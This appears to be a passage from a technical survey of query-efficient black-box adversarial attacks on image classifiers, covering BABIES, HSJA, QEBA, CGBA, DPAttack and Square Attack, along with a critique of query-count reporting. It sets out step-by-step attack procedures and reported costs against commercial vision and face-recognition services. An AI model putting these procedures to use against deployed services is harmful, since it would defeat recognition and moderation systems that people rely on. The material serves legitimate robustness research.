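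The formulas printed in the paper have the opposite sign in both places. An attacker using them would move to +0.67, where the parabola's value is 0.620, and record a loss of 0.607. An earlier version of the paper has the same signs. The attack's good results suggest that the signs are misprinted in the paper rather than wrong in the code.

The move to $s^*$ is a Newton step, the slope divided by the second derivative, along a single wave. ZOO's Newton version did the same along single pixels and was slower than the version without curvature. BABIES also avoids the problem of negative curvature because it uses the parabola only when neither shift lowers the loss. The denominator therefore cannot be negative, and $s^*$ stays within $\varepsilon/2$ of the current image. If all three losses are equal, there is nothing to gain and the attacker can stay put. The long shifts also limit the effect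 of noise. When $\varepsilon = 2$, a score error of 0.0001 changes the estimated second derivative by about 0.00006, compared with a second derivative of 0.03 in the example.

The attacker records the parabola's value as the current loss without measuring it. If that value is too low, a later shift that lowers the true loss can look like a failure. The error lasts until the attacker next accepts a shift they have queried.

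These shifts are much longer than SimBA's 0.2. For untargeted attacks on standard ImageNet networks, $\varepsilon$ is 2 and the L2 limit $\rho$ is 5, so the image can reach the limit after about seven successful rounds. From then on the attacker moves along the surface of the sphere of allowed changes. If $\delta$ is the current change and $t$ is the part of $q$ perpendicular to it, rescaled to length 1, the two trial changes are

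$$\delta_\pm = \cos\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho}\Big)\,\delta \;\pm\; \rho\,\sin\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho}\Big)\,t .$$

Both have length $\rho$. Each round turns the change by up to 23 degrees without making it larger.

### How much the parabola saves

Tran, Lu and Zhang (2021) give the clearest measurement in the earlier version, *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attack via Exploiting Loss Smoothness*. They added the parabola step to SimBA-DCT, kept SimBA's step size of 0.2, and attacked 200 ImageNet images. The query counts are means over successful attacks.

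| | SimBA-DCT | With parabola step | Change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, Inception v3 | 16,419 | 13,344 | −19% | 90.0% to 97.5% |
| Targeted, ResNet-50 | 8,761 | 6,343 | −28% | 95.5% to 100% |
| Untargeted, Inception v3 | 2,770 | 2,683 | −3% | 97.5% to 98.5% |
| Untargeted, ResNet-50 | 1,565 | 1,443 | −8% | 100% in both |

Both versions search the same waves, so the reduction in queries comes from using curvature. For targeted attacks on Inception v3, the gain is larger than the table shows, because the parabola step turned three quarters of the failures into successes. If each failure is counted as the full 50,000 queries, the mean falls by 28%. The untargeted reductions are small, but repeating the full 2021 attack on Inception v3 with 20 random seeds changed its mean by only about 1% in either direction, so chance in the search is unlikely to explain even the 3% reduction.

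Tran and colleagues also tried the method on pixels, using one image. The loss fell more slowly than with plain SimBA, and the errors of the fitted values were about ten times as large as along waves. The pixel version also adjusted its step size, and one image is little evidence, but the outcome is consistent with the results with ZOO. Second differences seem to become useful once the directions are smooth enough for a parabola to predict the loss between two queries.

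### Benchmark results

The 2022 version combines the parabola with long steps and the walk on the sphere. On 1,000 ImageNet-style images, targeted BABIES attacks had higher success rates than Bandits, SimBA-DCT and Square Attack, a random search over square patches. They also needed 39% fewer queries than the next best method on Inception v3 and 13% fewer on ResNet-50. In untargeted attacks, BABIES succeeded slightly more often than Square Attack but needed slightly more queries.

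On CIFAR-10, BABIES had the lowest median query count in all four tests on standard networks, but Square Attack had the lower mean in two of them. Tran and colleagues point out that a long attack on such a small image uses up all the available waves and has to start again.

BABIES made its largest gains on L2-robust networks. On ImageNet, it beat the next best success rate on a robust ResNet-18 by 18% in untargeted attacks and 29% in targeted attacks, and on a robust ResNet-50 by 19% in untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks on the ResNet-50, its success rate was close to that of Bandits, but it used half as many queries. Tran and colleagues suggest that BABIES does well on robust networks because their losses are closer to parabolas.

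Low frequencies alone cannot explain this lead, because SimBA-DCT searched similar waves and trailed by at least as much as the next best method. Step length may explain much of it. The limit for untargeted attacks on these networks was 12. With SimBA's usual step of 0.2, reaching that limit takes at least $(12/0.2)^2 = 3{,}600$ successful steps, which use more than 5,000 of the 10,000 queries allowed. BABIES used steps of 8 and could reach the limit in three. The 2022 experiments did not test long steps without the parabola, so it is unknown how much of the lead on robust networks comes from curvature.

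In Tran and colleagues' supplementary tests of untargeted attacks on ImageNet, two other attacks needed fewer queries than BABIES when they succeeded. One was the low-frequency attack of Li and colleagues, which learns from past successes which changes to try. The other was a surrogate-guided attack that builds on the work of Cheng and colleagues. But their success rates were about 10% lower than that of BABIES on standard networks and 20% to 30% lower on robust ones, so their mean query counts leave out many of the hard images on which BABIES succeeded.

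Low-frequency changes can be easy to see, and this is also a problem for BABIES. At an L2 distance of about 12, some of its images show wave patterns, especially against light backgrounds, while the grainier changes from Bandits are harder to notice at the same L2 distance.

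## Boundary curvature in label-only attacks

BABIES fits its parabolas to scores, which a label-only attacker doesn't have. This attacker learns only which side of the decision boundary an image is on, so the relevant curvature is that of the boundary. The boundary's curvature can be large when the Hessian of the loss is small, and vice versa.

### Curved losses and flat boundaries

Let the margin $M(x)$ be the amount by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's score. It is positive for misclassified images and zero on the boundary. If $g$ is the gradient of $M$ at a boundary point, then $n = g/\|g\|$ is the boundary's unit normal there, pointing into the misclassified region.

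Suppose the attacker moves a short distance $s$ from this point in a direction $t$ of length 1 that runs along the surface. If the boundary is curved, they then have to move some distance $y$ along $n$ to get back onto it. With $H$ as the Hessian of the margin, the margin after both moves is about

$$y\,\|g\| + \frac{s^2}{2}\, t^\top H t .$$

Setting this to zero gives $y = -\kappa s^2/2$, where

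$$\kappa(t) = \frac{t^\top H t}{\|g\|}$$

is the boundary's curvature in direction $t$. A circle of radius $R$ falls away from its tangent by about $s^2/(2R)$, so $|\kappa|$ is one over the radius of the best-fitting circle.

In a two-pixel example, the boundary is a circle of radius 10 around the origin, with the correct class inside. The margin $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 100$ produces this boundary. Its Hessian is $2I$ and its gradient on the circle has length 20, so $\kappa = 2/20 = 0.1$. The margin $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2} - 10$ produces the same boundary. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue on the circle is 0.1 and its gradient has length 1, so $\kappa$ is again 0.1.

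The margin $e^{10x_1} - 1$ has a flat boundary, the line $x_1 = 0$. On that line, its only nonzero second derivative is 100, in the gradient direction. The margin is constant along the line, so $\kappa = 0$.

More generally, replacing $M$ with $\varphi(M)$, where $\varphi$ is increasing and $\varphi(0) = 0$, changes no labels. On the boundary, the Hessian becomes $\varphi' H + \varphi'' g g^\top$, where $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian of $M$. The second term vanishes for directions tangent to the boundary, and $\varphi'$ cancels when we divide by the new gradient length, so the boundary's curvature is unchanged.

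The boundary bends around the correct class when $\kappa$ is positive, as in the circle, and around the misclassified region when $\kappa$ is negative. In the negative case, the misclassified region may be narrow and easy to miss. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at angles, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere and is meaningful only when measured over a finite distance.

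### Estimating the normal from labels

The low-frequency Boundary Attack makes random moves and keeps the ones that work, without ever estimating a normal. A later label-only attack called HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) does estimate one. The attacker takes an image $x_b$ on the boundary, shifts it by a small distance $\delta$ in random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$ of length 1, and computes

$$\hat\eta = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \phi(x_b + \delta u_i)\,u_i ,$$

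where $\phi$ is $+1$ if the shifted image is misclassified in the intended way and $-1$ otherwise. If the boundary is flat at this scale, the label gives the sign of $u_i \cdot n$. The sum therefore adds the directions that lean towards the misclassified region and subtracts the others. The parts unrelated to $n$ cancel on average.

QEBA, the attack of Li and colleagues, repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the normal at the current boundary point from 100 labels.
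2. Move along it. In round $t$, the length of the move is the current distance from the original image divided by $\sqrt{t}$.
3. Binary-search along the straight line back to the original until the image is on the boundary again.

HSJA uses the same loop but draws directions from the full image space, whereas QEBA draws them from a subspace. In the QEBA-F version, that subspace is the lowest quarter of DCT frequencies along each axis, which leaves 9,408 dimensions.

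For perpendicular directions and a very small $\delta$, Li and colleagues prove that the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

$$c_k\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{B}{k}} ,$$

where $k$ is the dimension of the subspace and $\rho$ is the share of the gradient's length inside it, so $\rho^2$ is the share $a$ of the squared gradient. The factor $c_k$ is about $\sqrt{2/\pi} = 0.80$ when $k$ is large. An attacker who measured exact slopes along the same directions would get about the same formula without it. Labels are therefore surprisingly informative here. On a flat boundary, the label-only attacker needs only about $\pi/2$, or 1.6, times as many directions for the same accuracy, although they must first spend queries on getting to the boundary.

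With 100 labels, the expected cosine is about 0.02 in the full space of a 224 × 224 colour image. Li and colleagues put it at around 0.06 for a 9,408-dimensional subspace with their measured $\rho = 0.5$, but their formula gives 0.04, so the subspace doubles the expected cosine rather than tripling it.

Curvature makes some of the labels wrong, because a shift along a direction $u$ that leans only slightly towards the misclassified region can end on the wrong side of a curved boundary. If $|\kappa|$ is the largest curvature, $n$ is the boundary normal and $\delta$ is the length of the shift, this can happen when $|u \cdot n|$ is below about $|\kappa|\delta/2$. For a normal lying in a $k$-dimensional search space, a typical value of $|u \cdot n|$ is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.0026 in the full space and 0.0103 in QEBA's 9,408-dimensional subspace. By this worst-case estimate, searching in the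 subspace lets the attacker use shifts four times as long before curvature makes the labels wrong, or somewhat less if part of the normal lies outside the subspace.

### QEBA's comparison of subspaces

Li and colleagues tested three subspaces of 9,408 dimensions each. QEBA-S enlarges small random patterns by smooth interpolation, and QEBA-F uses cosine waves. QEBA-I uses the main components of gradients that the attacker computes on five surrogate models, using 280,000 images. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet images, these shares of attacks got within a mean squared error of 0.001 (an L2 distance of 12.3) of the original:

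| | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA, full space | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| QEBA-S, enlarged patterns | 40% | 74% | 98% |
| QEBA-F, low frequencies | 42% | 76% | 96% |
| QEBA-I, gradient components | 36% | 74% | 98% |

QEBA-F did almost as well with 10,000 queries as HSJA did with 20,000. This roughly twofold reduction in queries matches the doubled cosine, because the schedule fixes the length of each move and the progress from a short move is proportional to the cosine.

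The three subspaces, built from cosine waves, enlarged patterns and surrogate gradients, are too close to rank, because one pair of images changes the result by two percentage points. At a stricter limit of 0.0001, an L2 distance of 3.9, they reached 66% to 70% after 20,000 queries, compared with 28% for HSJA. The surrogate gradients gave no visible advantage, and Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 of them are too few to find the main components of a space with 150,528 dimensions.

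### Why a straight search along the normal can fail

After estimating the boundary's normal, the attacker can search along it in a straight line from the original image. On a flat boundary, the true normal gives the shortest possible change, but the estimate's cosine with the true normal may be only a few hundredths.

Suppose a flat boundary is at distance 5 from the original image, and the current boundary point is at distance 80. The direction to that point has a cosine of 5/80 = 0.0625 with the true normal. If the estimated normal has a cosine of 0.04 with the true normal, a straight line from the original image along the estimate reaches the boundary at distance 5/0.04 = 125. The search has then increased the perturbation from 80 to 125, because the estimate was less accurate than the direction the attacker already had. If the misclassified region is narrow, the line may miss it.

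QEBA and HSJA avoid much of this by combining the two directions. They step along the estimated normal from the current boundary point, then move back towards the original image. How well this works depends on the length of the step along the normal, which is set by a schedule rather than by the boundary's shape.

### CGBA's semicircular path

In *CGBA* (2023), Reza, Rahmati and colleagues replace the straight line with an arc. Their label-only attack, the curvature-aware geometric black-box attack, works as follows:

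1. Find a first boundary point $x_b$ by binary search between the original image $x_0$ and an image that already has a suitable wrong class.
2. In round $t$, estimate the normal at $x_b$ from $30\sqrt{t}$ labels, using low-frequency shifts from the same 9,408 dimensions as QEBA-F.
3. Draw a semicircle from $x_b$ to $x_0$, in the plane that contains both images and the estimated normal, on the side towards which the normal points.
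4. Query images along the semicircle until one gets the correct class.
5. Repeatedly halve the angle between that image and $x_b$ to find where the path crosses the boundary. This crossing is the next $x_b$.

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, reuse this path and give the angles for step 4. The attacker tries 45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on, measured from the original image, with 0° at $x_b$ and 90° at the original.

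Let $D$ be the distance from $x_0$ to $x_b$, $v$ the direction to $x_b$, and $p$ the part of the estimated normal perpendicular to $v$, with both scaled to length 1. The image at angle $\psi$ is

$$x_0 + D\cos\psi\,\big(\cos\psi\; v + \sin\psi\; p\big),$$

and its distance from the original is $D\cos\psi$. Every image on the path is therefore closer to the original than $x_b$ is. The path also has to cross the boundary, since it starts at the edge of the misclassified region and ends at a correctly classified image. If the estimated normal points the wrong way, the crossing is at $x_b$ itself and the attacker loses only queries.

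On a flat boundary, the path does better than that. Let $\alpha = v \cdot n$ and $\beta = p \cdot n$. If $\beta$ is positive, the crossing is where $\tan\psi = \beta/\alpha$, at a distance of

$$\frac{D\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \beta^2}} .$$

This is the nearest boundary point in the plane. In the example above, if the estimated normal is perpendicular to $v$, the distance falls from 80 to 67. The attacker finds this best mixture of the two directions from a few labels, without choosing a step length. CGBA is "curvature-aware" in that its path always crosses the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape, but it never computes $\kappa$.

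### Strongly curved boundaries

The crossing on the semicircle can be a poor choice if the boundary bends tightly around the misclassified region. Reza and colleagues expect such a boundary in targeted attacks, where only one class counts as success. Their variant for this case, CGBA-H, first tries half the angle between $v$ and the estimated normal, then a quarter, then an eighth, until it finds a misclassified image on the semicircle. From there it searches in a straight line towards the original.

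Suppose the misclassified region is a disc of radius 1 whose centre is 10 from the original image, so its nearest point is 9 away. The current boundary point is 9.47 from the original, in a direction 5° to one side of the centre. With an exact normal, CGBA follows the semicircle across the disc and leaves it on the other side, 9.34 from the original. CGBA-H stops inside the disc, moves straight towards the original, and reaches the near edge at 9.10.

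On a flat boundary the order reverses. An exact normal takes CGBA to the nearest point in one round, while CGBA-H stops at half the angle. The experiments show the same reversal. Reza and colleagues attacked four ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images for untargeted attacks and 1,000 pairs for targeted ones. The median L2 distances on ResNet-50 were:

| | Untargeted: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | Targeted: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
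|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 13.42 | 3.76 | 2.49 | 64.27 | 34.58 | 17.68 | 7.99 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.71 | – | – | – | – |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 1.58 | – | – | – | – |
| AHA | – | – | – | 56.55 | 23.04 | 11.46 | 8.23 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.86 | 78.99 | 41.71 | 17.26 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.91 | 56.01 | 21.83 | 9.47 | 4.03 |

CGBA and CGBA-H perform similarly in untargeted attacks, with CGBA slightly better at the larger query budgets. In targeted attacks, CGBA-H roughly halves CGBA's distance at 5,000 and 10,000 queries. This supports the view that boundaries curve more in targeted attacks, but only indirectly, because the comparison measures distance rather than curvature. The attacker doesn't measure curvature either, and chooses the version based on whether the attack is targeted.

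In targeted attacks with few queries, CGBA-H barely beats AHA, which draws its trial images from a distribution centred on the average of past queries. The gap becomes large only after about 15,000 queries.

### Separating the path from the low frequencies

CGBA follows a different path from HSJA and also uses low-frequency shifts, while HSJA samples the full space, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either change. Including QEBA-F, which is HSJA with low frequencies, would have separated the two effects.

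GeoDA and SurFree allow a more controlled comparison with CGBA, since both also search low DCT frequencies. GeoDA estimates the normal but treats the boundary as flat and searches along a straight line. After 10,000 queries, its median distance is 3.2 times CGBA's. SurFree follows a semicircle in a random direction, without using queries to estimate a normal, and its median is 1.8 times CGBA's. The semicircular path and the estimated normal therefore both seem to help, even when all the attacks use low frequencies.

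These ratios are only rough estimates of each part's effect, because the attacks keep different fractions of the frequencies along each axis (half for SurFree, about a fifth for GeoDA and a quarter for CGBA) and divide their queries differently between rounds. In the same results, GeoDA did much better than HSJA at 1,000 queries but slightly worse at 10,000, so low-frequency sampling alone does not guarantee a smaller final change to the image.

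Targeted attacks also depend heavily on where they start. With one random image of the target class, the first boundary point was at a distance of about 85 from the original image after about 20 queries. Trying 50 such images and keeping the best direction reduced that distance by more than 30 but used about 110 more queries. This way of choosing a start doesn't require curvature or frequency information, and Reza and colleagues note that other attacks could use it too.

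### Very small shifts on real services

CGBA estimates boundary normals using Gaussian shifts with a standard deviation of 0.0002, for pixel values between 0 and 1. An 8-bit image stores pixel values in steps of about 0.004, so rounding would erase most of such a shift before it reached a commercial service. The published distances come from networks that accept unrounded values.

Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked two face-recognition services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure. They round each trial image before sending it, then use the change that remains after rounding instead of the intended direction. In their Face++ example with one pair of photographs, HSJA's image still showed two pairs of eyes after more than 6,000 queries, while QEBA's changes were smaller and smoother.

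Sending many nearly identical queries also makes an attack easy to detect. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that Blacklight, a defence that looks for similar queries, detected every HSJA attack, after nine queries on average.

### Newer designs

Three attacks from 2025 and 2026 take up parts of these ideas:

| | Answers used | Source of trial directions | Role of boundary curvature |
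|---|---|---|---|
| QEBA-F | Labels | Low-frequency waves | None |
| CGBA | Labels | Low-frequency waves | Path copes with it |
| GSBA-K (2025) | Scores | Low-frequency waves | CGBA's path |
| DPAttack (2026) | Labels | Noise matched to the image's own frequencies | Analysis only |
| Latent Geometric Chords (2026) | Labels | A trained autoencoder | CGBA's path |

*GSBA$^K$* adapts CGBA's semicircular path to score-based attacks. The attacker first estimates a gradient at the original image and follows it to the boundary, which gives a better starting point than following a random direction. At the boundary, they again estimate the normal from 9,408 low-frequency dimensions, but weight each direction by the change in scores instead of a plus or minus sign. They then follow the semicircular path.

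Based on the comparison of slopes and labels above, exact scores would save about a third of the queries used to estimate normals. Scores may help more in the search for a starting point, where labels give no information until the image has crossed the boundary. The attack also covers the harder goal of changing all of the classifier's top $K$ predictions at once. In the targeted version, the attacker has to find a region where $K$ chosen classes are the top $K$ predictions, and a random starting point is unlikely to be close to one.

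### Latent Geometric Chords

Khine and colleagues run CGBA's search in the compressed space of an autoencoder, where a short list of numbers stands for each image. Let $z_0$ be the list for the original image and $G$ the decoder. For any other list $z$, the trial image is

$$x_0 + G(z) - G(z_0).$$

Adding only the difference between two reconstructions keeps fine detail that the autoencoder would otherwise blur. The search then estimates normals and follows semicircles in the space of $z$. It has no explicit frequency limit, since the autoencoder determines which changes are available.

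According to the paper, this construction doubles the dimension of the search space from $k$ to as much as $2k$. The $2k$ bound applies to differences between any two reconstructions. During an attack on one image, $G(z_0)$ is fixed, so the formula only shifts the set of reconstructions to pass through the original image, and the set's dimension stays at most $k$.

The reported gains also depend on how well the baselines ran. These are median L2 distances on ImageNet after 10,000 queries:

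| | ResNet-50: untargeted | Targeted | ViT: untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGBA, original results | 0.86 | 17.26 | 1.10 | 10.06 |
| CGBA-H, original results | 0.91 | 9.47 | 1.15 | 8.84 |
| CGBA, rerun by Khine and colleagues | 5.32 | 74.10 | 1.40 | 8.29 |
| CGBA-H, rerun by Khine and colleagues | 5.79 | 50.85 | 1.48 | 8.46 |
| Latent Geometric Chords | 1.77 | 11.16 | 2.88 | 5.63 |

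Khine and colleagues report that their attack, Latent Geometric Chords, makes targeted changes on ResNet-50 six times smaller than those in their own CGBA runs. Those runs were far weaker than the published ones, even though the listed settings match. Their HSJA runs were much closer to the earlier results, with a targeted median of 18.18 compared with 17.68. Latent Geometric Chords made larger changes on ResNet-50 than the CGBA paper reported for its better version at each goal (CGBA for untargeted attacks and CGBA-H for targeted ones), although the two papers used different images.

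The comparison on ViT, a vision transformer, is more trustworthy because the reruns roughly agree with the original results. The new attack's untargeted changes were about twice as large as CGBA's, while its targeted changes were about a third smaller than those of either version. Its untargeted changes still scored better on measures of visual similarity, which suggests that the autoencoder makes them hard to see.

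In the targeted attack, if the compressed target image fails to produce the target class, the attacker adjusts it with up to 50 gradient steps on a classification loss. The paper does not specify which model supplies these gradients. If they come from the classifier under attack, those runs are not label-only.

### DPAttack

DPAttack, from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, works under an L-infinity limit and doesn't estimate the boundary's normal. The attacker looks for a pattern of plus and minus signs, one per pixel value, that reaches the boundary with the smallest change $r$ to every value. To build a starting pattern, they split the original image into small blocks and measure how much each DCT coefficient varies between blocks. They then draw random coefficients with the same variances and keep only the signs of the resulting pixels. The full attack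 can also start from a pattern of coloured squares if that reaches the boundary sooner.

This assumes that classifiers are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in the image. The evidence for this is uneven. On a ViT, the correlation between sensitivity and image statistics was 0.81 to 0.93 across the three channels (one for brightness and two for colour). On ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for the colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness, the channel the networks were most sensitive to.

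The starting pattern nevertheless works well on ResNet-50. It reached the boundary at a median L-infinity distance of 0.069, compared with 0.341 for Gaussian noise. With a limit of 0.05, the full attack succeeded on 55.0% of images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA, the strongest older attack in the test. After 1,000 queries, the success rates were 97.5% and 93.5%.

The search itself also differs from ADBA's. ADBA flips the signs of equal-sized groups of pixel values and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. DPAttack groups neighbouring values that have the same sign in the starting pattern, so a flip doesn't cut through the pattern's patches. An ablation separates the two changes. These are success rates within 500 queries on a ViT and on an adversarially trained WideResNet-50:

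| Starting pattern | ViT: ADBA's search | DPAttack's search | WideResNet: ADBA's search | DPAttack's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| All plus signs | 75.5% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Matched to the image's frequencies | 75.5% | 85.5% | 28.5% | 47.0% |

The frequency-matched start was much better than noise, but with ADBA's search it did no better than a start of all plus signs on the ViT and considerably worse on the WideResNet. A pattern of all plus signs has the lowest possible frequency. The benefit of matching the image's frequencies therefore appears only when the search preserves the pattern.

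DPAttack chooses its queries without using curvature. Using full access to the network, the researchers track the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian as an estimate of the boundary's curvature. They report that DPAttack passes through regions of higher curvature than ADBA does, and suggest that this helps it reduce the change to the image faster.

On a network like ResNet-50, that number does not measure how the boundary bends. Near the boundary between two classes, the cross-entropy loss is about $\log(1 + e^{M})$ for an untargeted attack, where $M$ is the difference between the two logits. At $M = 0$ its Hessian is

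$$\frac{1}{4}\, g g^\top + \frac{1}{2} H .$$

ResNet-50 is piecewise linear, so $H$ is zero inside each linear region and the largest eigenvalue is $\|g\|^2/4$. Doubling all the logits would quadruple this eigenvalue without moving the boundary or changing a label. The reported averages on ResNet-50, 68,502 for DPAttack's starting points and 58,736 for Gaussian ones, therefore mostly reflect how steep the margin is. The averages also don't match attack speed well. ADBA's starting points had the lowest average, 39,408, yet ADBA was the fastest of the older attacks at most query budgets.

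## What the query counts show when methods are compared

A label-only attack has no natural finish, because the attacker can always spend more queries on bringing the misclassified image closer to the original. Its query count therefore depends on where the researchers stopped counting. Guo, Frank and Weinberger and Guo, Gardner and colleagues both list average counts for untargeted label-only attacks on ImageNet. Two people worked on both papers, but the numbers are far apart:

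| | Guo, Frank and Weinberger | Guo, Gardner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 14,217 | 123,407 |
| Low-frequency Boundary Attack | 2,926 | 30,000 |
| Opt-attack | 71,100 | 71,100 |

The low-frequency version took 2,926 queries to bring the average L2 distance down to 6.98, the distance that Opt-attack, another label-only attack, had reached in its own paper. The figure of 30,000 comes from a rerun with default settings, which ended at an average distance of 6.34. This larger figure is almost certainly the query budget rather than the number needed to succeed. An average over many images is unlikely to be so round unless every run used the same number of queries. In the earlier paper, 30,000 was the whole budget, and Hyperband keeps the attack going until the budget is used up. If the two runs are otherwise comparable, the last 27,000 queries reduced the average distance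 by only 9%.

The Boundary Attack's two counts differ for another reason, which is that different teams ran it to different distances. Guo, Frank and Weinberger ran their own implementation until it reached a distance of 6.98. Guo, Gardner and colleagues copied their count of 123,407 from the Opt-attack paper, where the attack was run to an average distance of 5.98. The code and images probably differed too. The stricter distance may explain much of the gap, since this attack slows down badly near the end, but nobody has measured how much. Opt-attack's counts agree only because both Guo papers copied the same number.

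In both columns, the low-frequency version appears to need four to five times fewer queries than the original. The ratio in the second column is a coincidence, because it compares one team's query budget with the number of queries another team used in its run.

### Limits, budgets and targets

A score-based attack usually stops at the first misclassification, which makes its count easier to interpret. The count still depends on how large a change the researchers allow. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, ran SimBA-DCT on a ResNet-50 with an L2 limit of 5. Successful attacks took 582 queries on average, compared with 1,283 in SimBA's own paper, which set no limit. (The original paper also reports 582, but as the median, apparently by coincidence.)

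The limit probably accounts for most of this. With SimBA's usual step of 0.2, the change reaches a length of 5 after 625 successful steps, or about 900 queries. An attack that needs a longer change fails, and the average excludes its queries. The failure rate was 12.7%, compared with 2.2% in the original results.

Other differences are harder to explain. Guo, Gardner and colleagues report that Bandits, the attack from *Prior Convictions*, took 5,251 queries on average and succeeded on 80.5% of images, with an average L2 distance of 5.00. Andriushchenko and colleagues report 939 queries and a success rate of 93.2% for the same attack on the same type of network, with an L2 limit of 5. If the first average counted each failure as 10,000 queries and the successes took 939 on average, it would be only about 2,700, so something else must have differed as well, perhaps the query budget.

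The choice of classifier can affect the query count as much as the choice of attack. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05, Square Attack took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. Targeted attacks also need many more queries. *BlackboxBench* allowed 100,000 for them because most of its attacks could not fool the classifier on a single image within 10,000. Access to scores matters even more. Without it, Ilyas and colleagues' attack needed more than 200 times as many queries.

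Even within a single experiment, the mean and median query counts can support different conclusions. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried two starting patterns for a simplified version of their attack. Vertical stripes gave a median of 48 queries and a mean of 401, while uniform random noise gave a median of 132 and a mean of 393. The stripes cut the median by almost two thirds, but a few hard images cancelled the gain in the mean.

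### Leaving out the failures

Most papers average only over successful attacks, which can make the worse attack look cheaper. In this invented example, two attacks each have 10,000 queries per image:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | 300 | 600 |
| 3 | 400 | 800 |
| 4 | 3,000 | Failed |
| 5 | 6,000 | Failed |
| Mean over successes | 1,980 | 600 |

Attack B needs twice as many queries as A on the three images where it succeeds and fails on the other two, yet its mean over successful attacks is 600, less than a third of A's 1,980. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises B's mean to 4,360 and leaves A's unchanged, because A succeeds on all five images. On the three images where both succeed, the mean is 300 for A and 600 for B. The median over all five images also ranks A ahead, with 400 queries against 800, and does not depend on the number assigned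 to a failure.

Dividing the mean by the success rate does not solve the problem, because B's figure becomes 600/0.6 = 1,000, which is still well below A's. *BlackboxBench* uses this ratio to compare how hard different networks are to attack.

The same reversal happened in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, with an L2 limit of 5 and 10,000 queries per image:

| | SimBA-DCT | Square Attack |
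|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 35.5% | 7.1% |
| Mean over its own successes | 651 | 1,100 |
| Mean over images where SimBA-DCT, Square Attack and Bandits all succeeded | 647 | 352 |
| Mean with each failure counted as 10,000 | 3,970 | 1,732 |

SimBA-DCT takes 41% fewer queries than Square Attack by the usual statistic, but 84% more on the shared images. Both corrections put Square Attack ahead, though the shared images exclude the hardest cases and a failed attack might have needed far more than 10,000 queries.

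Different attacks also tend to fail on the same images. *BlackboxBench* sorted images by query count and found some on which every attack failed or needed many queries. It attributes this partly to their distance from the decision boundary. The average query count of an attack that often fails therefore comes from an easier set of images.

### Google Cloud Vision

Tests on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, don't provide a common standard either, because researchers have used different goals. The service returns a list of concepts with scores instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes, so each team had to define success for itself.

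| | Low-frequency Boundary Attack | SimBA | BABIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Put a new concept at the top of the list | Remove the original top three concepts | Remove the original top three concepts |
| Scores used | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on the change | Mean squared error of 0.001 | None stated | L2 distance of 12 |
| Query budget | Not stated | 5,000 in the reported results | 2,000 |
| Result | Example images, already fairly inconspicuous after 1,000 queries | About 70% success on 50 images | 82% success on 50 images, with 205 queries per success |

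In the first test, Guo, Frank and Weinberger found that the original Boundary Attack could not make a small enough change within 8,000 queries. The low-frequency version did much worse in Guo, Gardner and colleagues' test than in the first, succeeding on only 25% of images within 5,000 queries. Their test required removing three concepts, which is harder than replacing one. The attack also had to work without scores, while SimBA could lower the highest score among the three concepts step by step.

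SimBA and BABIES had the same goal and loss, so their results are more comparable. If each failure counts as the full 2,000 queries, BABIES averages about 530 per image. Guo, Gardner and colleagues quote a price of $1.50 per thousand queries. At that price, 530 queries cost about 80 cents and 5,000 cost $7.50.

However, the two attacks build up their changes to the image at very different rates. If SimBA used its normal step of 0.2, its change could reach an L2 length of about 12 only near the end of 5,000 queries. Tran and colleagues used longer steps with BABIES, so their changes could reach that size much sooner, which probably explains part of why BABIES needed fewer queries. The images also came from different collections, and Google may have updated the service between the tests. The results show that a few hundred queries can be enough to fool a real service, but they do not isolate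 the benefit of fitting a parabola.

### How Square Attack works

Square Attack is a useful rival for both ideas because it uses neither a Hessian nor cosine waves. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed it as a random search that changes one square patch at a time. With an L-infinity limit of $\epsilon$, the attacker does the following:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change every colour channel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
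2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, add $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ to all its pixels.
3. Clip the result so that no value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. Each channel in the square now has the same change everywhere, $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, except where a pixel value would leave its valid range.
4. Query the image, and keep the new square if the margin loss falls.
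5. Repeat with smaller squares as the attack goes on.

The attack uses one query per trial and does not estimate a gradient. On a 224 × 224 image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide. Their area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 trials and at several later points, so the last squares in a 10,000-query attack are 3 pixels wide.

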